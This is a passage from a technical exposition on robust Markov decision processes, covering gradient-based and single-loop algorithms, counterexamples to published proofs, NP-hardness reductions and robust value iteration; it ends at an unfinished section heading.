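Li had already sketched a proof for convex, compact s-rectangular sets. Li proposes replacing the set with a slightly smaller one that has no flat sides, then letting the difference between the two shrink to zero. A linear function can be highest along a whole edge of a polygon, but it is highest at a single point on a set without flat sides, such as a disc. The worst environment in the smaller set is therefore unique, and dominance follows. The sketch needs some repair for thin sets. If we add all the averages of the two environments in the example above, the set becomes a line segment. Any smaller convex set inside it is a shorter segment or a single point, and all the environments on a segment still tie when the policy mixes equally.

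A more direct argument appears to prove the conjecture when the costs are known and the starting distribution covers every state. It averages occupancy measures, as in a known environment, but on the adversary's side. Suppose first that the set is convex. Let P₁, …, Pₖ be worst environments for π, with weights wᵢ, and let dᵢ(s) be the time shares of π in Pᵢ. Because the set is s-rectangular, all of these environments give the same value V(s) in every state. Now average their tables separately in each state, giving more weight to the environments in which π spends more time there:

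P̄(s′|s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s) Pᵢ(s′|s, a) / Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s).

P̄ belongs to the set, because the set is convex and the adversary may choose separately in each state. It is also a worst environment. In every state, each Pᵢ attains the maximum in the equation for V, and so does any average of them. Adding up the flow constraints of the Pᵢ with the weights wᵢ shows that the time shares of π in P̄ are d̄(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s). Therefore

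Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ(s) Qᵢ(s, a) = d̄(s) Q̄(s, a),

where Q̄ is the action-value function in P̄. Divided by 1 − γ, the left side is the average of the gradients and the right side is the gradient in P̄.

Every subgradient of the worst-case cost is the ordinary gradient in some worst environment. The gradients of the worst environments therefore form a convex set, which makes the faulty step in the 2025 proof correct. Gradient dominance in the worst environment that gives the subgradient then bounds the excess cost, with the constant 1/((1 − γ) min μ). If the uncertainty set is not convex, replacing each state's set with its convex hull doesn't change any policy's worst-case cost, because a linear function has the same maximum over a set and over its convex hull.

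The argument uses rectangularity both to give all the worst environments the same values and to mix those environments in different proportions in different states. The boat's adversary can do neither, because the river flows in the same direction for both towns. The average of the two environments' gradients keeps the boat motoring, but it is not the gradient in either environment.

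## Updating policy and environment in turn

DRPG searches for a nearly worst environment before every policy update, and the search can take many more steps than the update itself. Updating the policy and environment together takes less computation. Each round changes the policy slightly to lower the cost and the environment slightly to raise it.

### Circling instead of settling

The simplest method of this kind is *gradient descent-ascent*. For f(x, y) = xy, where x minimises and y maximises, it repeats

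x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx,

with both updates using the old values. The solution is (0, 0), but each step multiplies x² + y² by exactly 1 + η², so the players spiral outwards. From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, their distance from the solution grows from 1 to 1.64 in 100 steps and to 12 in 500. Smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it. If y reacts to the new value of x instead of the old one, the players go round a closed loop and still don't settle.

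The average of their choices behaves much better. Each step changes x by −ηy, so the average of y over T steps is (x₀ − x_T)/(ηT), and a similar formula holds for x. With η = 1/√T, the spiral stays bounded and the average approaches the solution:

| Steps | Step size | Distance of the last pair | Distance of the average pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.64 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.65 | 0.009 |

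The machine's owner and the adversary can circle in the same way. At the solution, the owner runs the machine with probability 5/36 and the adversary sets θ to about 0.114. When the parts are harder than they are at this θ, running the machine is cheaper than servicing it, so the owner runs it more. Once the probability of running exceeds 5/36, softer parts raise the cost, so the adversary softens them. Servicing then becomes cheaper, and the owner runs the machine less.

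Averaging works for xy because the function is convex in x and concave in y, but it can fail badly for policies. If the toll is the only cost, the driver with two maps pays nothing by always turning left or by always turning right, but the average of the two policies costs 1/4. In the boat example, DRPMD alternated between drifting only in A and drifting only in B. The average of those two policies costs 1.94 whichever way the river flows, while always drifting costs 0.10.

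Control theorists encountered a more dangerous form of instability in *linear-quadratic control*, where the state follows a linear equation and costs are quadratic. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) cites a 2020 case study by Zhang, Hu and Başar on the stability and convergence of adversarial training in such systems. In a one-dimensional example, a controller corrects an error z by −Kz at each step, while an adversary adds Lz. The cost of a step is z² + (Kz)² − 3(Lz)², where the last term penalizes the adversary for the force it uses. Without an adversary, the best K is about 0.62, which gives a total cost of 1.62 if the error starts at 1. But with that K, an adversary that sets L = K keeps the error from shrinking and still adds about 0.24 to the cost at each step, so the total cost is infinite. Adversarial training that starts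 from this K therefore starts with an infinite worst-case cost, although K = 1 would limit it to 2. In discounted problems with bounded costs, the total cost stays finite, but training can still cycle.

### SRPG: tying each player to its recent past

Lin, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, stop the cycling by giving each player an anchor, a running average of its own recent choices. Their method, SRPG, applies gradient steps to

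J(π, P) + (r₁/2)‖π − π̄‖² − (r₂/2)‖P − P̄‖²,

where π̄ and P̄ are the anchors. The two added terms penalise each player for moving away from its anchor. If r₁ and r₂ are large enough, the new function is convex in π and concave in P. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy takes a projected gradient step down.
2. The environment takes a projected gradient step up, using the new policy.
3. The anchor π̄ moves a fixed fraction of the way to π.
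4. The anchor P̄ moves a fixed fraction of the way to P.

Adding anchors to the simultaneous steps on xy turns the outward spiral into an inward one. With η = 0.1, r₁ = r₂ = 1 and anchors that move a tenth of the way at each step, the distance from the solution falls from 1 to 0.32 in 100 steps and to 0.002 in 500.

Lin and colleagues assume that costs lie between 0 and 1, that the uncertainty set is convex and s-rectangular, and that the time a policy spends in a state is at most a fixed multiple of that state's starting probability. They then prove that after K rounds at least one pair (π, P) is nearly stationary for both players, meaning that, to first order, neither can gain more than order K^(−1/4) by changing alone.

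To get from there to a global guarantee, they use a dominance property of the worst-case cost Φ, which they cite from Wang and colleagues and from Li and colleagues without proving it. The property fails for some uncertainty sets. Kitamura and colleagues list whether it holds for s-rectangular sets as an open problem, although the averaging argument given earlier appears to settle the question when the costs are known.

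SRPG's guarantee turns out not to need this property. Suppose (π, P) is exactly stationary for both players. Gradient dominance in a known environment makes π optimal for P. The environment's side has its own version of gradient dominance when the set is s-rectangular, because the worst tables for the separate states always combine into an environment in the set. So P is also worst for π. For any other policy π′,

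Φ(π) = J(π, P) ≤ J(π′, P) ≤ Φ(π′),

and π is therefore a robust minimum. If the pair is only nearly stationary, the excess cost of π is at most the sum of the two players' dominance bounds, which is again of order K^(−1/4). The resulting guarantee applies to the policy in that round and not to its anchor, but the rate is the same as in the published theorem. Without rectangularity, P may be only a local maximum, and the first equality fails.

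Lin and colleagues compared SRPG with DRPG on Garnet problems with up to 10 states and γ = 0.95, using both s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets. SRPG converged faster in all eight tasks, and DRPG sometimes oscillated. Both methods had the same combined number of policy and environment updates. DRPG may make up to 200 environment updates for each policy update, so 1,000 total updates can include only about five policy updates, compared with 500 for SRPG. This is a real advantage of a single loop, but it provides little evidence about the solution either method eventually reaches.

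An inventory experiment used uncertainty sets that were not s-rectangular, so the guarantee no longer applied. With between 200 and 500 states, SRPG was 2.4 to 15 times faster than DRPG at reaching the cost that DRPG attained after 15,000 updates. This experiment also compared SRPG with DRPG rather than with the exact robust minimum.

Both methods improved quickly at first and slowly later. Lin and colleagues explain this with a bound in which the excess cost grows as exp(distance/C), where distance is measured from a region of nearly optimal policies. The constant C is at least √(SA)/(1 − γ), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For their smallest Garnet problem, this means C is at least about 110, while no two policies are more than 3.2 apart. The exponential factor is then at most 1.03, which is far too small to explain the fast start.

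### A bound from the two players' regrets

Guha (2023), in *Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics*, names both obstacles, the nonconvex objective and the interaction between policy and environment, and tries to avoid them with an argument about regret. Converted to costs, round t of the main algorithm is as follows:

1. The policy player adds up the cost functions J(π, P₁), …, J(π, Pₜ₋₁) of the environments so far, subtracts a random linear term, and chooses the policy πₜ that minimises the result. This rule is *Follow the Perturbed Leader*. The noise is meant to keep the player from being predictable.
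2. The environment player sees πₜ and chooses a worst environment Pₜ for it.

Projected gradient descent does the minimisation in the first step, and projected gradient ascent does the maximisation in the second.

Let v be the average of J(πₜ, Pₜ) over T rounds, and let R_π and R_P be the two players' average regrets. By the definition of regret, the highest average cost of π₁, …, π_T in any single environment is v + R_P. For any fixed policy π, v is at most R_π plus the average of J(π, Pₜ), and that average is at most Φ(π). Therefore

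max over P of the average of J(πₜ, P) ≤ Φ(π) + R_π + R_P.

This argument averages costs rather than policies, so it does not use convexity, unlike the argument for averaged choices in a convex-concave problem. It also holds for every uncertainty set. If each Pₜ is exactly the worst case for πₜ, then R_P is at most zero. An earlier theorem bounds the regret of Follow the Perturbed Leader by a term of order T^(−1/2), even for nonconvex losses. Guha concludes that the error shrinks like T^(−1/2) for every convex uncertainty set, apart from the errors of the two gradient searches.

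The inequality itself is correct. The difficulties lie in what it measures and in whether the players can keep their regrets small.

### Mixtures are not stationary policies

The left side of the inequality is the worst-case cost of a *mixture*. To use the mixture, the decision maker draws one of the T policies at random before the process starts and follows it throughout. The adversary knows the T policies but not which one was drawn. One limitation Guha lists is that the method produces a series of policies that are robust only when used together.

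A mixture can do better than every stationary policy. Suppose the driver now has to pay at the second junction whichever way she turns, 1 for the turn that used to incur the toll and 1/2 for the other. If she turns left with probability x at the first junction and y at the second, her cost is

x(1 − y/2) on map L, and (1 − x)(1 + y)/2 on map R.

Always turning left has a worst-case cost of 1/2, and so does always turning right. Choosing between these two policies by a fair coin toss gives an expected cost of 1/4 on either map. But the best stationary policy has a worst-case cost of 1/3, attained for example at x = 1/3 and y = 0. No stationary policy does better, because the cost on map R is at least 1/3 if x is below 1/3, and the cost on map L is at least 1/3 if x is above 2/3. For x between these values, the average of the two costs with weights 1 − x and x is 3x(1 − x)/2, which is at least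 1/3, so at least one of the costs is too.

A good mixture therefore need not contain a good policy. The mixture here has a worst-case cost of 1/4, but each of its two policies has a worst-case cost of 1/2, and no stationary policy gets as low as 1/4. In a known environment, some stationary policy would always do as well as the mixture. A mixture may be enough for someone who can store many policies and draw one at the start, but it does not solve the problem for stationary policies.

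### An environment that sees the draw

The next difficulty affects the mixture itself. The regret theorem for Follow the Perturbed Leader averages over the noise in each round while treating that round's loss as fixed. This is valid only if the player who picks the loss can't see the noise. But in Guha's algorithm, the environment player picks the loss after seeing πₜ, which already depends on the noise.

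A problem with a single decision shows that this matters. A courier can go by road or by ferry. In fair weather, the road costs 2 because of traffic and the ferry is free. In a storm, the road costs 1 and the ferry costs 9. The environment is the probability of a storm, which can be anything from 0 to 1. This set of environments is convex and s-rectangular. The robust policy takes the road with probability 0.9 and has an expected cost of 1.8 in either weather.

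The courier's expected cost is linear in the probability of taking the road, so Follow the Perturbed Leader chooses a single route in each round. If it chooses the road, the environment responds with fair weather, and the ferry's running total improves by 2 relative to the road's. If it chooses the ferry, the environment responds with a storm, and the ferry's total worsens by 8 relative to the road's. The courier therefore takes the road about four times for every ferry trip. Any other long-run ratio would make the gap between the totals grow in proportion to T. The noise is only of order √T, so it changes the order of the trips but not this ratio in the long run.

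The resulting mixture, 80% road and 20% ferry, costs 1.6 in fair weather and 2.6 in a storm. Its worst case stays 0.8 above the robust minimum however long the players continue, and is worse than always taking the road, which costs at most 2. The policy player's regret is 1.6 per round, because the courier's average cost is 3.4 and either route alone would have cost 1.8 in the same weather. The T^(−1/2) theorem is therefore false as stated, even when both players solve their problems exactly.

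One remedy is to have the environment player respond to the policy player's probabilities instead of the single policy drawn from them. Guha also proposes a variant in which the environment player responds to all the policies drawn so far, so that a single draw matters little. If the courier's opponent does this, the two players follow a classical procedure called fictitious play, and the mixture approaches 90% road and a cost of 1.8. In larger problems, however, both remedies still depend on gradient searches finding global solutions.

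### Can gradient descent do the policy player's search?

The policy player must minimise a sum of costs over many environments. Guha's Lemma 5.4 states that such sums are gradient-dominated, which would let projected gradient descent find the global minimum.

The two-environment problem by Li contradicts this. There, q is the probability of starting with action 1, and a and b are the probabilities of choosing action 0 in the two rooms. Let s = a + b, which lies between 0 and 2. The sum of the two costs is

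(1 − q)s + 2q(1 − s) = s + 2q − 3qs.

At q = s = 0 the sum is 0, and it rises at rate 1 in s and rate 2 in q, so this point is a strict local minimum. It is not a global minimum, because the sum is −2 at q = 1 and s = 2.

Every run in that problem starts in the same state, so the constant in the lemma would be infinite. To rule out this escape, let a share w of runs start in the first state and a share δ in each room. The sum becomes

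w(s + 2q − 3qs) + δ(2 − s).

The sum now rises at rate w − δ in s and 2w in q, so the local minimum remains whenever δ is less than w. For w = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the sum is 0.1 at the local minimum and −1.8 at the global one. Starting a few runs in the final states would only add a constant to the sum, and a little noise can't remove the minimum because the sum rises at a positive rate in every direction. Always motoring the boat is another counterexample, since that policy is a local minimum of the average cost over the two directions of flow.

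The proof in Guha's appendix goes wrong when it replaces the better policy's time shares with the current policy's. With only one environment, this replacement is valid because the best action in each state never has a negative saving. But a sum over several environments can include a saving in one and a loss in another for the same action in the same state, and the time shares in those environments change by different factors.

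Starting from q = a = b = 0, switching to action 0 in room 0 loses 1 in environment 1 and saves 2 in environment 2. Under the better policy, q = a = b = 1, the share of time spent in room 0 is 0.05 in environment 1 and 0.95 in environment 2, so the switch contributes 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 1 = 1.85 to the total saving. Under the current policy the shares are reversed, and the same switch contributes 0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.85. No positive multiple of −0.85 can be an upper bound on 1.85.

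### Can gradient ascent do the environment player's search?

The environment player faces only the current policy, so its objective involves no sum. Lemma 5.5 states that this player's problem is gradient-dominated over any convex uncertainty set. If that were true, projected gradient ascent would approximate the worst-case cost over convex polyhedra in polynomial time. Approximating that cost is NP-hard, so the lemma can't hold unless P = NP.

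The shipment that travels by sea or by land is a counterexample. In the climate without storms (θ = 0), the slope of its expected cost is −1, so the adversary can't raise the cost to first order with a small change in θ, even though the cost there is only half the maximum. Starting a small share of runs in each of the other states changes the slope only slightly, so poor coverage isn't the reason here either.

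The proof in the appendix first bounds the adversary's gain by letting every state-action pair lead to whichever next state is worst. Its faulty step is to treat this bound as the gain from a single environment in the set. For the shipment, that environment would need certain storms at sea and certain heat on land, but storms are certain only at θ = 1 and heat only at θ = 0. The step is valid if the set allows the worst next state for all pairs at once. For other convex s-rectangular sets, we can repair the proof by choosing the worst allowed table in each state, and SRPG also relies on this state-by-state choice.

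### The GridWorld runs

Guha tested the algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the opposite corner, which ends the run, and −1 for every other step. Each uncertainty set contained all transition tables within a distance τ of a randomly generated one. This distance was the sum of absolute errors or the Euclidean distance over the whole table, so the error allowed in one state depended on the errors in the others. For τ from 0.1 to 0.5, the worst-case return improved at roughly the T^(−1/2) rate, and DRPG's curves were very similar.

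These runs are only weak evidence for the theorem, because the plots show the worst-case return of each round's policy, whereas the theorem concerns the mixture. Guha searched for the worst transition table with a general-purpose constrained optimiser, which may stop at a local solution when the set of allowed transition tables links the states. If it does, the true worst-case return is lower than the plotted one. DRPG can also stop at a suboptimal local minimum, so similar curves for the two methods can't show that either found the most robust policy.

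## How hard the problem is for any algorithm

A bad local minimum stops a method that only takes small downhill steps, but another kind of search might avoid it. The boat's policy consists of two drift probabilities. Trying every pair in steps of 0.01 means evaluating 10,201 policies for each direction of flow, and always drifting comes out best. This search doesn't scale, because the same grid for 20 states with two actions each would give about 10⁴⁰ policies. An algorithm that scales would need a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

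Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (P ≠ NP). To prove that robust policy optimisation is NP-hard, one shows how to translate every instance of a known NP-hard problem into a robust decision problem whose solution also solves that instance.

### Two environments and a list of numbers

Li starts from *set partition*, which asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with the same sum. The policy makes one decision per number. Action 0 incurs that number as a cost in environment 1 and nothing in environment 2, while action 1 does the reverse. Costs add up without discounting. For the numbers 3, 1 and 2, a deterministic policy has these options, apart from those that swap the two environments:

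| Numbers the policy pays in environment 1 | Cost in environment 1 | Cost in environment 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 and 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 and 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two costs always add up to 6, so the worst case is at least 3, and it equals 3 exactly when the numbers are split into two groups with equal sums. The numbers 4, 1 and 1 also add up to 6 but can't be split this way, and the lowest worst case they allow is 4. An algorithm that found the best deterministic policy would therefore solve set partition.

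This construction does not work for randomised policies. A policy that tosses a fair coin at every decision incurs each number half the time in either environment, so its worst-case cost is 3 for both lists.

Li therefore adds states that make randomising expensive. Each number w now has four states, A, B, C and D. In environment 1, going left in A leads to B, which costs w, and going right leads straight to D, which is free. Going left in B leads to C, where the policy pays a penalty of 1 before reaching D, and going right leads directly to D. From D the process moves on to the next number. Environment 2 swaps left and right in both A and B. If the policy goes left with probability p in A and q in B, this number adds

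p(w + q) in environment 1, and (1 − p)(w + 1 − q) in environment 2.

The sum of the two is w + pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The penalty terms, pq and (1 − p)(1 − q), are both zero only if the policy always goes left in A and right in B, or always right in A and left in B. A worst-case cost of 3 therefore requires a deterministic policy and an even split. A policy that chooses left or right with equal probability in every A adds 1/2 per number to the sum, so its worst-case cost is at least 3.75 for either list. The penalty plays the same role as the toll in the example of the driver with two maps.

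Li extends the result to discounted problems by adding a final state where no more costs arise. This also requires making all routes past a number equally long and scaling up later costs to cancel the discounting.

Evaluating a policy in these problems takes only two systems of linear equations, so all the difficulty is in choosing the policy. But the theorem is about finding an exactly optimal policy, and set partition is hard only when the numbers are enormous. With 100 numbers up to 1,000, it can be solved quickly using a table of the possible group sums, which has at most 100,001 entries. With 50-digit numbers, the table is far too large, but distinguishing an even split from one that misses by 1 also takes about 50 digits of precision. The theorem doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that always gets within 1% of the minimum.

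### Even a rough solution can be hard to find

With a longer list of environments, rough solutions are hard too. For any fixed discount factor, Kitamura and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find a policy whose worst-case cost is within ε of the robust minimum, for every

ε < 0.5γ³/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 this limit is about 3.6, on a scale where total costs range from 0 to 10.

Their proof uses *3-SAT*, a standard NP-hard problem about true-or-false variables. It resembles planning a single recipe for a party. Each variable is an ingredient, which the recipe either includes or omits. Each "clause" is a guest with three wishes, such as garlic, no nuts, or chilli, who is happy if the recipe meets at least one of them. The problem is to decide whether some recipe makes every guest happy.

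The robust problem has one environment per guest:

1. The start state leads to the state of the guest who has come.
2. The policy picks one of that guest's three wishes, which leads to the state for that ingredient.
3. The policy uses the ingredient or leaves it out.
4. If this meets the guest's wish, there are no costs. Otherwise, the process enters a state that costs 1 per step forever. After discounting, this costs γ³/(1 − γ), or 7.29.

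The policy can pick a suitable wish for each guest because each guest has a separate state. But the garlic state is the same for every guest, and a stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it must treat garlic the same way for everyone.

If some recipe makes every guest happy, the policy can follow it and always pick a wish that the recipe meets. The cost is then 0 in every environment. Now suppose no such recipe exists. Any policy gives a recipe made of the ingredients it uses more than half the time. This recipe fails some guest on all three wishes, and for each of those wishes the policy does the wrong thing with probability at least 1/2. So when that guest comes, the policy's expected cost is at least half of 7.29, or 3.645, whichever wish it picks.

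Tossing a fair coin for every ingredient has a cost of exactly 3.645 for any guest. The robust minimum is therefore either 0 or 3.645, and we can tell which by finding a policy within 3.6 of the minimum. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a policy with a lower cost than the coin toss when a zero-cost policy exists.

With three ingredients, there are eight recipes. If eight guests cover every combination of wishes for and against the three, each recipe disappoints exactly one guest, and the robust minimum is 3.645. If one guest is absent, the recipe that disappoints only that guest satisfies all the others, and the minimum is 0. Eight recipes are easy to check, but with 100 ingredients there are about 10³⁰ recipes.

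Because a policy's cost and its subgradients are easy to compute in these problems, subgradient descent can't reach a nearly optimal policy in polynomially many updates for every finite list of environments unless P = NP. Poor coverage doesn't explain this. Every run here begins in the same state, but spreading 1% of the starts evenly over all the states changes no policy's cost by more than 0.1, and the gap between the two possible minima stays above 3.4. Kitamura and colleagues use this kind of argument to show that, even with full coverage, no dominance constant that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem works for all these sets of environments.

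Both reductions depend on the policy having no memory. A cook who remembered the guest could always meet the chosen wish, at zero cost. In Li's problem, the first move reveals the environment, so a policy with memory could avoid every later cost. If it tossed a coin at the first number, 3, its expected cost would be 1.5 in either environment. But Grand-Clément reports that finding the best policy with memory is also NP-hard in general, even with two environments.

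### Several cost tables and robust constraints

Uncertain costs create no bad local minima when the transition probabilities are known and the starting distribution covers every state. Dynamic programming solves problems with sa-rectangular transitions when the costs are known. Kitamura and colleagues proved that combining uncertain costs with sa-rectangular transitions can make the problem NP-hard, even if the adversary has only finitely many cost tables and finitely many choices for each transition. The result holds for ε below γ²/(2(2 − γ)), or about 0.37 when γ = 0.9.

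In the proof, each guest has a cost table instead of an environment. The adversary chooses which guest comes separately for each action in the start state, so the transitions are sa-rectangular. It also chooses one guest's cost table. In that table, the guest's own state costs 1/(2 − γ), or about 0.91, and the other guests' states cost 0. The process now stays forever in the ingredient state it reaches. Each step in the state of an ingredient on that guest's list costs 0.91 if the policy meets the guest's wish for it and 1 if it doesn't. The states of all other ingredients cost 0.

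The total cost from the guest's state is at least 9.09 if the guest who comes matches the cost table, and at most 9 otherwise. The adversary therefore does best to make the two match, which recreates the earlier problem with smaller differences in cost. The robust minimum is 8.18 if some recipe makes everyone happy and 8.55 otherwise.

This matters for *robust constrained* Markov decision processes, where a policy must minimise one cost while keeping the worst cases of several others below a limit. For example, a delivery robot might have to be fast while limiting battery wear and noise. In a known environment, each limit is a linear constraint on the occupancy measure, so the problem is still a linear programme. With sa-rectangular transitions, however, even deciding whether any policy meets all the limits is NP-hard. If every guest's cost table becomes a constraint with a limit of γ/((2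 − γ)(1 − γ)), or about 8.18, some policy meets all the limits if and only if some recipe makes every guest happy.

Dynamic programming can find the policy with the lowest worst case for any one of these costs, but finding one policy that works for all of them is hard. The 2025 algorithm for robust constrained problems relied on the false claim of gradient dominance. Unless P = NP, no corrected proof can give it a polynomial-time guarantee for every such problem.

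### What other hardness results cover

Earlier results left open whether finding a nearly optimal policy is hard when evaluating a given policy is easy. The theorem by Wiesemann and coauthors concerns evaluation, while Kitamura and colleagues describe three other results about choosing a policy. Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001) proved NP-hardness only for deterministic policies. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) claimed that approximate optimisation is hard for general uncertainty sets, but their proof is not public, and it is unclear whether the difficulty comes from evaluating policies or choosing them. Ou and Bi (2025) proved that finding an exactly optimal policy is NP-hard for finite lists of environments, but did not address approximation.

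Li also traces reductions from satisfiability problems to a 2007 thesis by Le Tallec and to work by Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021). In those reductions, the number of environments grows with the formula, whereas Li needs only two. The number also grows in the 3-SAT proof by Kitamura and colleagues, which needs one environment per clause. Neither their theorem nor Li's settles whether approximate optimisation is hard with just two environments.

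Grand-Clément's notes contain two newer theorems, whose proofs ChatGPT found. Both show that evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard even for convex, rectangular sets if the cost of a step depends on the next state as well as the current state and action. The proofs use *cliques*, groups of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. Finding the size of the largest clique is NP-hard.

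The theorem for r-rectangular sets uses just one factor, so every state has the same distribution p over the next vertex. With rewards converted to costs, a step costs 1 if it goes between joined vertices and 0 otherwise. By the Motzkin–Straus theorem, the highest expected cost per step that the adversary can achieve is 1 − 1/k, where k is the size of the largest clique, so finding the worst environment also gives k. In a triangle, for example, the adversary visits each vertex with probability 1/3, and the expected cost per step is 2/3, the probability that two successive vertices differ.

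This is consistent with the efficient method for evaluating policies on r-rectangular sets, which assumes that a step's cost doesn't depend on the next state. Under that assumption, the same factor is worst for every state, because the adversary tries only to reach next states with high future costs. In the clique problem, the worst next vertex also depends on the current one, but the adversary must use the same distribution at every vertex.

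The other theorem covers s-rectangular sets in which the costs are uncertain too. Only one state has uncertainty, but the adversary's choice of probabilities there also determines the cost of moving to each vertex. As before, the expected cost is a product of two uncertain quantities and has a maximum of 1 − 1/k.

### What NP-hardness leaves open

A problem can be NP-hard even if most of its instances are easy. Programs for 3-SAT solve many formulas with thousands of variables, and Li's instances are easy when the numbers are small. We can't tell from these theorems whether robust problems estimated from real data resemble the hard instances.

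A short list of environments can also have structure that makes the problem easier. Li points out that two environments form an s-rectangular set if they differ in only one state. If the policy has a choice in only one state, there are no bad local minima, no matter how the environments differ.

We can also use a method that has no guarantee and check its result. For a finite list of environments, we can run subgradient descent from many starting policies, compute each result's exact worst-case cost, and keep the best. To limit how much better another policy could be, we can solve each environment as an ordinary Markov decision process. No policy's worst-case cost can be lower than the highest of these minimum costs. For the boat, the minimum is 0.10 in both environments, and always drifting costs 0.10 in both, so always drifting is optimal. For the cook, the bound is always 0, because the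 cook can fully satisfy any one guest. If the search finds nothing better than 3.645, we can't tell from the bound whether a better recipe exists.

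## Structural assumptions that make robust policies computable

In the boat and cook examples, one hidden fact (the direction of the river or the identity of the guest) affects several states at once. If the adversary can instead choose separately in each state, a nearly optimal policy is usually easy to compute.

Suppose the adversary could decide for each town separately whether it is downstream. Against a boat that always motors, it would make both towns downstream. Every departure would then lead through the lock, and the worst-case cost would rise from 0.505 to 4.79. Drifting for a day in either town would now lower the cost by 0.47, so always motoring would no longer be a local minimum. Always drifting would still have a worst-case cost of 0.10, because a drifting boat never enters the lock. The enlarged problem therefore has the same best policy and guarantee as the original.

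### Value iteration against the worst case

For an sa-rectangular set, let V(s) be the lowest worst-case cost from state s. It solves the *robust Bellman equation*

V(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + γ × max over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′)],

where U(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions allowed for that pair. The equation finds the worst distribution for each pair separately. This is legitimate because any combination of these distributions is an environment in U.

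*Value iteration* starts from any guess for V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. If two guesses differ by at most δ in every state, the sums differ by at most δ and the brackets by at most γδ. Taking a maximum or a minimum can't increase the largest difference. Each iteration therefore multiplies the distance to the solution by at most γ, which makes the update a *contraction*.

Consider again the machine whose parts may be soft in one state and hard in the other. An unserviced machine breaks with a probability between 0 and 0.2, and a repair fails with a probability between 0 and 0.2, independently. Starting from V = 0 in both states, the values are:

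| Iteration | Cost of running | Cost of servicing | V(working) | V(broken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Limit | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.10 |

In the first iteration, future costs are set to zero, so running looks better. In the second, being broken costs 1 more than working, so the adversary sets both failure probabilities to 0.2. Running then costs 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18, while servicing costs 0.10, so servicing is better. A broken machine costs 1 for the lost day plus 0.18 for the chance that the repair fails. Servicing remains the better action in every later iteration.

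Grand-Clément bounds the number of iterations the method needs to reach a given accuracy. Here, 70 iterations are enough for an error of 0.01. The policy that looks best after those iterations has a worst-case cost within 0.18 of the minimum from every starting state. Unlike gradient descent, the method doesn't need a starting distribution that covers every state.

*Policy iteration* takes fewer steps, but each step takes more computation. It computes the exact worst-case values of the current policy, switches each state to the action that looks best under those values, and repeats. If the owner begins by always running the machine, the worst-case values are 1.8 and 2.8. Servicing once would cost 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.72, so the owner switches. The new values are 1.00 and 2.10, no further switch helps, and the method stops.

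### When the order of moves stops mattering

In an s-rectangular set, the adversary picks one table P_s for all the actions in a state together. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = min over π(·|s) of max over P_s of Σₐ π(a|s) [c(s, a) + γ Σ P_s(s′|a)V(s′)].

The policy may now need to randomise, since a table that is bad for one action can be good for another.

With V held fixed, the sum above is linear in the action probabilities and linear in the table, so the minimax theorem applies within each state if the set of tables is compact and convex. It doesn't apply to the total cost J, which isn't convex-concave. The choices for the separate states then combine into one policy and one environment that are best responses to each other. This is how Grand-Clément proves that the minimum and maximum can be exchanged for compact, convex, s-rectangular sets. No policy with memory can then beat the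 best stationary one, because a stationary policy is already optimal in that environment.

With an sa-rectangular set, convexity isn't needed because the worst distribution for each action doesn't depend on the action probabilities. An adversary who moves first therefore does as well as one who moves second. Some deterministic policy is also optimal.

Grand-Clément's example with an irrational solution illustrates the s-rectangular case. Restated with costs instead of rewards, it describes a visitor outside a building with two doors. Each day exactly one door is open, door 1 with probability p and door 2 otherwise, and the visitor can try only one. A day outside costs 1. Door 1 admits her in the evening, so that day still costs 1, while door 2 admits her in the morning, so that day is free. Once she is inside, there are no further costs. The discount factor is 1/2, and the adversary picks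 p between 0 and 1.

If she tries door 1 with probability x each day, her expected cost is 2/(1 + x) when door 1 is always open and 2x/(2 − x) when door 2 is always open. The worst p is always one of these two extremes. The costs are equal when

x² + 2x − 2 = 0,

so x = √3 − 1, or about 73%, and the robust minimum is 2/√3, or about 1.155. An adversary who had to move first could force the same cost by choosing p = √3 − 1. Both doors are then equally good, so every policy is optimal in that environment. Knowing the worst environment is therefore not enough to recover the robust policy, even though the robust policy is optimal there.

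Now suppose that one door is permanently open and the other permanently shut, so p can only be 0 or 1. The set is still s-rectangular but no longer convex. The best stationary policy and its cost don't change, and value iteration still finds them. But an adversary who moves first can force a cost of only 1, and a visitor with a memory can achieve that by trying door 1 on the first day and door 2 on the second. Her cost is then exactly 1 whichever door is open.

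The same thing happens in the example with a good and a bad state, where a policy with memory identifies the environment from its first move. With γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy earns a reward of about 2.37, and the policy with memory earns about 4.29. The set of environments in this example is s-rectangular and lacks only convexity. If the adversary could also choose the even average of the two environments, either action would lead to the good state half the time. Every policy would then earn about 2.37 in the averaged environment, so memory would not help.

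Grand-Clément shows that a policy never needs to mix more actions in a state than one plus the number of independent uncertain parameters there. The visitor faces one such parameter, p, so she would need to randomize between at most two doors even if she had ten that all depended on p.

### A convex problem with extreme numbers

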